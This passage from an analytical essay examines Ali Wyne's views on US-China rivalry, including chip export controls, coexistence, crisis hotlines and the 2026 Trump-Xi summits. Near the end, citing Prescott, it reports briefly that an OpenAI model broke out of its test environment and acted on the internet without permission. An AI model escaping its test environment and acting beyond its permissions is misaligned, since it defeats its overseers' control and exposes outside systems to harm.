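Restricting the H200 seems to keep the yard small because it is a single product. But it is also a general-purpose chip that can train a shopping assistant or a military planning system, so a restriction has to block commercial and military users alike. Michael Horowitz, another speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, thinks China's armed forces are eager to use American chips for military planning systems. American officials have changed the limit several times, and it now falls somewhere between the H200 and Blackwell. Wyne criticises the H200 decision's effect on American credibility, but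 he doesn't propose a performance limit or say whether he would have blocked the sale.

"Small yard, high fence" fits chipmaking machines best. Only a handful of companies make them, and each machine helps produce a very large number of chips, so blocking a few sales can achieve a lot. It is harder to decide how old or slow a machine must be before China can have it. Immersion machines also make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so banning them all would affect industries well beyond AI and weapons. Wyne treats the Dutch and Japanese controls as an achievement worth preserving, but he doesn't say which machines they should cover.

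Rented chips are the most awkward case for export controls. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China, so blocking shipments to China does not stop it. To close that gap, BIS had to regulate data centres worldwide and require licences for five countries that are not American adversaries. The technology inside the yard hardly changed, but the controls now reach more companies in practice, and a data-centre company in Thailand or Brazil may have to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Wyne's 2020 and 2022 essays predate the argument over remote access, and his 2025 and 2026 comments don't address it.

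"Small yard" describes the number of technologies to be protected, but not the number of countries, customers and ordinary transactions officials must police to protect them. It also sets no threshold for which technologies belong in the yard, so someone who wants to ban every immersion lithography machine and someone who wants to sell the H200 can both claim to favour a small one. Wyne's endorsement of the phrase is therefore less informative than it sounds.

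### The case for strong controls

McGuire argues that chips are the one part of AI in which the United States has a large advantage. He thinks China is level or ahead in data, talent, algorithms, electricity and applications. According to published company plans, Huawei won't have a chip as capable as the H200 until 2028, and its 2026 chip was going to be worse than its 2025 one. McGuire isn't sure that China will make anything dramatically better than the H200 within a decade. On this view, selling the H200 to China gives it a chip it can't make itself, in the area where it is weakest.

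He and his colleagues also reject the commercial argument for selling. The same Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's chips for every buyer, and supply is short, so Doshi points out that a chip sold to China may be one fewer for an American company. Horowitz says that using exports to drive out Chinese competitors has failed in every other product category for decades. McGuire wants American technology to dominate world markets, by which he means American chips running American models in American data centres. An H200 running a DeepSeek model in an Alibaba data centre would strengthen the competition.

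Many supporters of the controls argue that China's progress doesn't refute the case for them, because the US government never properly enforced them. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" while claiming to want to win the AI race. Feith (2026), a former Trump administration official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that vast quantities of the most advanced American AI technology appeared to have reached China.

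There is good evidence for the loopholes. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from a group that lobbies for tighter controls, cites a Justice Department indictment over more than $2.5 billion in diverted Nvidia servers. McGuire writes that the cloud company Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars' worth of chips without licences because it was nominally Singaporean. American authorities are investigating the company over possible diversion to China. McGuire adds that suppliers can legally sell AI chips to the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, because the controls don't cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

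This is a serious problem for Wyne's reading of the record. If Chinese developers trained their models partly on smuggled or rented American chips, their success is weak evidence of what they could do without those chips. But the objection is limited, because policymakers have to judge controls by the enforcement they can realistically expect, and four years after the first nationwide rule they were still discovering large gaps.

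The other strong argument for controls is about timing, and it depends on how AI will develop. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks think AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, which could make a lead of months decisive. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and others expect AI to follow a more ordinary course, and think tighter controls would only hasten Chinese self-reliance. Wyne's point that the United States can't hold China back indefinitely doesn't refute the first view, because its supporters need the controls to work for only a few years.

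### What the controls have achieved so far

*The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that China's chipmaking equipment industry has matured faster than seemed plausible a few years ago, and that Huawei is building factories in Shenzhen to make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale as early as 2026. However, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reached that stage in 2018, and Estevez put Chinese chips a couple of generations behind the best.

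The gap in AI models is much smaller than the gap in chips. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Chinese models were several months behind American ones, and a year later the best of them still trailed by months. Better algorithms can make up for some missing computing power, and smuggling and renting chips provided some more. So a large lead in chips has given the United States only a modest lead in models, which supports Wyne's doubts about how much export controls can do. McGuire would answer that the lead in models would be even smaller without the controls, and that selling H200s may let Chinese companies close it.

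There is less evidence that looser controls would slow China's drive for self-reliance. When Washington offered the H20, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. By May 2026, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), Beijing felt less urgency about winning relief from the controls. One participant in ChinaFile's September 2025 discussion *Chips and Soybeans*, apparently Wyne, helps explain why. He says China expects the United States to obstruct its technological progress whoever is president. If so, most of the damage Wyne warned about in 2020 has already happened, and a few years of chip sales won't undo it. That weakens one of his main reasons for restraint.

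Rhodium Group has modelled how much policy could still matter. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent through American cloud providers. In the tighter one, Washington ends H200 sales and enforces its rules on smuggling and remote access, which doubles the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make for itself:

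| American lead in computing power, 2030 | China struggles to expand chip production | China expands it successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Lind and Mastanduno are right that tighter controls push China into expanding successfully, the American lead in 2030 would be five times, the same as if Washington had loosened the controls and China had struggled. On these figures, a backfire would only cancel the benefit of tightening, although the United States would still have lost the sales and risked Chinese retaliation.

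The table also shows that tighter controls achieve far more if China struggles to make its own chips. Its ability to make them depends largely on whether it can get chipmaking equipment, and the United States can't withhold enough of that equipment without help from the Netherlands and Japan. Wyne may be too pessimistic about whether those two countries will cooperate, but he is right to treat their cooperation as more important than the sale of any particular chip.

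## Competing while keeping channels open

The last two questions in the 2020 essay concern how the rivalry might end and what it might do to the United States. Wyne doesn't think China is about to take over as the leading power, or that the rivalry will unite and strengthen Americans. Most of his advice follows from these two views. Washington might want to do almost anything to stop China if it were about to take over, and Americans would have less reason to calm the rivalry if it were going to unite and strengthen them.

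### Is China likely to displace the United States?

A power transition happens when a rising country replaces the leading one, and many scholars fear that such a change leads to war. Wyne gave two reasons for thinking one unlikely. First, China doesn't seem to want the job of running a global order. He cited the scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro, who concluded that Beijing had no interest in a web of alliances or in keeping forces around the world. Second, each country has serious weaknesses but also strengths that will last. In early 2020 his ledger looked roughly like this:

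| | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% of world output; the dollar; unrivalled universities, innovation and military reach; perhaps the best population outlook of any major power | Failed interventions in the Middle East; a reputation damaged by the financial crisis; political polarisation; allies' doubts about its reliability |
| China | An economy two-thirds the size of America's, up from about 12% in 2000; more trade than any other country; about a third of world growth; a modernising military | The slowest growth in almost 30 years; debt of about 310% of GDP; 73 million fewer working-age people by 2030 than in 2018; wary neighbours; advisers afraid to be candid with Xi |

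He concluded that the most likely future was "indefinite coevolution", in which the two countries keep adjusting to each other and testing what each would sacrifice for its vital interests.

The two countries' strengths and weaknesses make a collapse on either side look unlikely, but they offer less reassurance about outcomes short of collapse. China would not need to run a world order to seize Taiwan or to lead in most important technologies. Wyne's best answer is that Australia, India, Japan and South Korea are powerful countries that distrust Beijing and are drawing closer together, so China would struggle to dominate even its own region.

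Some of the American strengths have since faded. In 2021 Wyne counted the country's alliances among its unique advantages. He expected close coordination on China with Britain, Australia, India and Japan, and looser cooperation with European and Southeast Asian partners. By 2026 he saw allies hedging against Washington too. In Bateman and Wyne's *What Trump Really Wants From China* (2026), a Carnegie podcast from April, he said that the overall balance of power was shifting in China's favour, though he still expected both countries to endure.

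### Will rivalry renew the United States?

Janan Ganesh, a *Financial Times* columnist, suggested that the lack of a rival since the Cold War was a disaster for American politics and that China might be "an unexpected blessing". Wyne doubted this, because the Soviet Union had been an easier enemy to unite against. Its ideology was meant for the whole world, while China had at most a rough idea of a different order. Fu Ying, a senior Chinese legislator, admitted in 2016 that her country was ready to criticise the existing order but not "to propose a new design". Americans also disagreed about the threat, and only 31% thought the United States should try to contain China. Wyne added that uniting behind a bad policy, such as trying to block everything China wanted, would do no good.

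The record since then is mixed. Fear of China helped persuade members of both parties to pass the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022, which provided about $52 billion for the chip industry, but funding one industry falls far short of renewing the country. In February 2026, Wyne told The Wire China that China's rise was not bringing Americans together, and that young people worried far more about affording a home or having skills that employers still want.

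### How Wyne would compete

Wyne therefore starts with changes that would make sense whatever China did. The Wyne essay of 2020 lists five:

- Return basic and applied research to its Cold War average share of the federal budget. The share was 1.7% in 2017, against 3.6% in 1965.
- Modernise immigration rules to attract and keep highly skilled people.
- Shift the focus of foreign policy from the Middle East to the Indo-Pacific.
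- Use private money to finance a credible economic programme abroad.
- Rebuild confidence that democracy can raise up the middle class and produce new policies.

Research is the only item with a figure attached. The 1965 baseline is high because it fell during the Apollo programme. Research's share of the budget also falls whenever spending on pensions and health care grows faster, even if research budgets are rising. With a federal budget of about $4 trillion in 2017, raising that share from 1.7% to 3.6% would have cost roughly $75 billion a year.

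The US economic programme abroad had even further to go. Washington had just set up the International Development Finance Corporation with a budget of $60 billion, while Chinese companies signed Belt and Road contracts worth about $128 billion in the first eleven months of 2019.

Wyne conceded that the list might seem naive, given American politics. Of the items on it, the shift away from the Middle East has gone worst. By the time of the Bateman and Wyne podcast, the United States was at war with Iran and sending parts of a missile-defence system from South Korea and Marines from Japan to the region. Immigration conflicts with security policy, because some of the scientists America wants to attract are Chinese. Wyne asked how the government could reduce espionage without a broad crackdown on Chinese immigrants, but didn't offer an answer.

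He calls the general approach "running faster" rather than trying to "out-China China". Each country has advantages that the other can't easily copy, and he would advise neither to imitate the other. He borrows the idea from George Kennan, the American diplomat whose 1946 "Long Telegram" shaped policy towards the Soviet Union. Kennan argued that America's ability to compete abroad depended on its health at home.

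The slogan is hard to apply to subsidies, because a subsidised chip factory in Arizona could count as running faster or as copying Beijing. Wyne reported in *Asia Policy* that Biden's economic adviser Brian Deese defended public investment in "champion industries" in 2021 partly because China was already doing it.

### What competitive coexistence means

Wyne expects the United States and China to compete indefinitely without either defeating the other. He calls this competitive coexistence, or sometimes cohabitation.

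From Nixon to Obama, the United States pursued engagement with China, with some hedging. It drew China into the world economy while strengthening ties with China's neighbours, and many supporters hoped that trade would make China more liberal. Coexistence doesn't depend on China becoming more liberal. In 2020 Wyne advised Washington to assume that the Communist Party would survive and that American influence over how it governs would keep shrinking.

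In his October 2020 Carnegie essay, Wyne saw no sign of a US-China détente, a deliberate relaxation of tension like the one between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s. Competitive coexistence could include a détente but doesn't require one. The United States and China could coexist while relations stayed tense for decades.

Wyne objects to calling the rivalry a new Cold War because the last one ended when the Soviet Union dissolved. In "US-China: tiers of cohabitation", published by the Lowy Institute in 2021, he argued that the comparison implies one side can win, though it is hard even to say what victory would look like between countries so dependent on each other. China is also a much larger economic rival than the Soviet Union, whose economy never exceeded about two-fifths the size of America's. By 2018, 128 of 190 countries traded more with China than with the United States.

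Wyne doesn't always use "coexistence" in the same way. In October 2020 he wrote that the US-China relationship seemed to have turned from competitive coexistence into "systemic antagonism", which treats coexistence as something already lost. In 2026 he described it as something the two countries still had to build. His separate forecast that neither country will disappear doesn't imply peace, since both could survive and still fight a war.

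### Why keep talking?

Wyne's case for keeping channels open begins with the forecast that neither government can get rid of the other, which means they will have to deal with each other. People who expect the Communist Party to fall will reject that forecast, but they still have reason to talk. American and Soviet leaders signed arms agreements while each side hoped its own system would outlast the other's.

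He also argued in 2020 that the world had little hope of managing climate change, economic instability and pandemics without at least "a modicum of US-China coordination". Covid-19 complicates this argument, because it gave both governments a reason to cooperate, yet they blamed each other and relations sank to their lowest point since 1979. The lesson may be to agree on procedures before an emergency, because trust is hard to build during one.

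A more practical argument for keeping channels open is that a minor military encounter could grow into a conflict neither side wants, as Campbell and Wyne (2020) warned in *The Growing Risk of Inadvertent Escalation Between Washington and Beijing*. (Kurt Campbell later coordinated Biden's Asia policy.) The United States might act out of defensiveness and underestimate how well China could fight near its own coast, while China might press ahead and underestimate America's willingness to respond. Cyberattacks add to the risk, because a country that loses contact with its forces might fear a nuclear strike is coming and launch first.

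Washington and Moscow reduced such risks with a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military incidents. The United States and China had only a few modest arrangements, including a 1998 agreement on maritime consultations. Campbell and Wyne gave five reasons:

- Beijing doesn't want Washington to see it as a Soviet-style military opponent, especially while its forces are weaker.
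- American forces operate close to China, but Chinese forces rarely operate close to America. Campbell had compared safety rules for these encounters to giving seat belts to speeders.
- China's leaders think their power is growing and don't want agreements that might limit it.
- Washington deters opponents by displaying its strength, while Beijing prefers to keep them guessing.
- Both governments cut military contacts to show displeasure about other disputes.

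Campbell and Wyne still recommended measures like the Soviet ones, though the obstacles they listed would make these hard to get. Most of the obstacles are Chinese calculations that Washington can't change just by asking for talks, although it can at least stop suspending contacts itself. China's military progress may have made it less worried about exposing weakness, but its growing confidence makes it less willing to sign agreements. Moscow was most willing to sign them when it thought its power was declining, and Wyne said in April 2026 that Chinese officials increasingly believe America is the declining power.

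### Does economic dependence prevent conflict?

Wyne argues for keeping the United States and China connected through trade because greater independence could make states more aggressive. In his 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Democracy Digest's *Dangers of detachment* quotes at length, he called this problem "weaponized detachment". It is the opposite of "weaponized interdependence", the term the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use for states that exploit their control of financial or information hubs to coerce others. A self-sufficient China would have less to lose by attacking Taiwan than a China that relies on Western customers.

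Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 while Europe was still a major customer for its gas. The invasion doesn't refute Wyne, who claims only that detachment could make states bolder, but it does show that a leader who wants something badly enough may accept the economic cost. Grinberg also points out in *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* that wars don't always end trade. A government that expects to keep trading during a war has less reason to be deterred by the threat of losing that trade.

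A more direct objection from supporters of decoupling is that dependence lets Beijing coerce the United States. Grinberg describes their fear that China could strangle the American economy in a crisis. In Responsible Statecraft's *Trump and Xi meet on a 'rotting' diplomatic foundation* (2026), the analyst Jake Werner describes how the rare-earth restrictions of 2025 brought Trump back to negotiations. Five months later, the Commerce Department greatly expanded its blacklist of Chinese companies, and China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump threatened to cancel a meeting with Xi, then reversed himself.

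Wyne said on the Bateman and Wyne podcast that the two countries could turn "mutual vulnerability" into "mutual restraint". The events of 2025 support him, since fear of economic damage stopped the escalation. But they also support advocates of decoupling. Dependence restrains a government because the other side can exploit it, as Beijing did when it got Washington to back down by threatening US supplies.

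The difficulty for Wyne's argument is that each government would like to be independent while the other stays dependent. If both act on that, they will end up with the detachment he fears. In 2023 he advised managing the risks of dependence and detachment together. That would allow Washington to find other sources of rare earths while leaving most ordinary trade alone, but his advice doesn't settle how much dependence is enough to restrain both sides.

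Bateman said that calming relations made sense if the present arrangement suited the United States, but that Americans might later regret having strengthened China, especially if the two countries fought over Taiwan. Wyne replied that mutual restraint was "only the start" and that the economic relationship still had to change. He also wanted the administration to speak more consistently about Taiwan, because differences between Trump and his secretaries of state and defence could embolden Beijing. Wyne agreed with Bateman's suggestion that the United States should use any calm to renew itself.

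### What Trump might give away

Critics of summits fear that a president eager for a deal will trade away security measures, and Wyne partly shares that fear. He told The Wire China that the lopsided deals he expects, which he calls "asymmetric bargains", might extend to Taiwan. He could imagine Xi telling Trump that he could be remembered as the president who did most to prevent a war over Taiwan, and Trump responding by reducing American support for the island. Trump also has fewer China experts around him than in his first term.

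Wyne nevertheless agrees with Trump about talking to Xi more often and looking for more cooperation. He thinks these instincts are sound but that Trump changes his mind too easily and has gutted the national security staff who could turn them into policy.

This defence works better for some channels than for others. The United States can set up a naval hotline or agree on how warships should signal to each other without conceding anything on Taiwan. A meeting between presidents is riskier, because both want something to announce. The argument about accidental escalation mainly supports routine contacts between officials and officers, though Trump and Xi may have to approve those contacts first.

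### The 2026 meetings and AI

Trump postponed his trip to Beijing because of the Iran war and went in May. Before the trip, Wyne advised consolidating the trade truce that the two sides had reached in South Korea the previous October. In Sinica's *Constructive Strategic Stability*, a podcast recorded just after the summit, host Kaiser Kuo judged that the leaders had extended the truce but agreed on little else beyond an order for about 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed imports of American beef. Wyne agreed that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, but found it "very illuminating". He recalled that Chinese officials had worked hard during Trump's 2017 visit to convince him that Xi was his equal. According to the podcast's summary, Wyne's main conclusion was that Trump had stumbled into a more sober appreciation of Chinese power.

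Beijing's phrase for the relationship, "constructive strategic stability", can be read as a promise of mutual restraint. It might also let China accuse Washington of breaking that promise whenever Washington did something Beijing disliked. ChinaFile's *We Can Live with China (But Drop 'Constructive Strategic Stability')* (2026) argues that Xi won control of the agenda before Trump landed. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, claimed that the American side "does not accept" independence for Taiwan, which goes further than Washington's usual wording. Kuo saw no dramatic change in the American position, but Wang's claim shows how Beijing can use a summit to press for one.

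Wyne and Kuo also discussed whether AI could become a durable basis for cooperation. AI fits Wyne's argument about shared dangers, although he did not list it among them in 2020. It is harder to cooperate on than climate change or pandemics because Washington restricts China's access to the chips AI needs.

Xi visited the White House on 24 September. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, found more personal diplomacy than economic progress. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the meeting advanced new trade and investment mechanisms and launched a dialogue on AI, but left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

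The two governments described the AI talks differently. According to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026), Wang said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

Prescott (2026) argues in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the opportunity was wasted. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment and acted without permission on the internet. Trump's team had announced an AI hotline before the summit, but it might amount to little more than the treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier agreeing to take each other's calls. Prescott also cites a *WIRED* report that a more formal version had neither Trump's approval nor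 China's explicit agreement.

A working hotline would be the closest AI equivalent to the naval agreements that Campbell and Wyne admired. If an American model broke into Chinese systems by accident, officials in Washington could quickly explain that it wasn't a deliberate attack. They could do this without settling the dispute over chips, much as the 1972 agreement made encounters at sea safer without ending the naval rivalry.

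In November Trump and Xi met again, this time with Vladimir Putin. In *Yalta this is not*, Maddox (2026) judged that the meeting offered little for American interests and created risks for Ukraine. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
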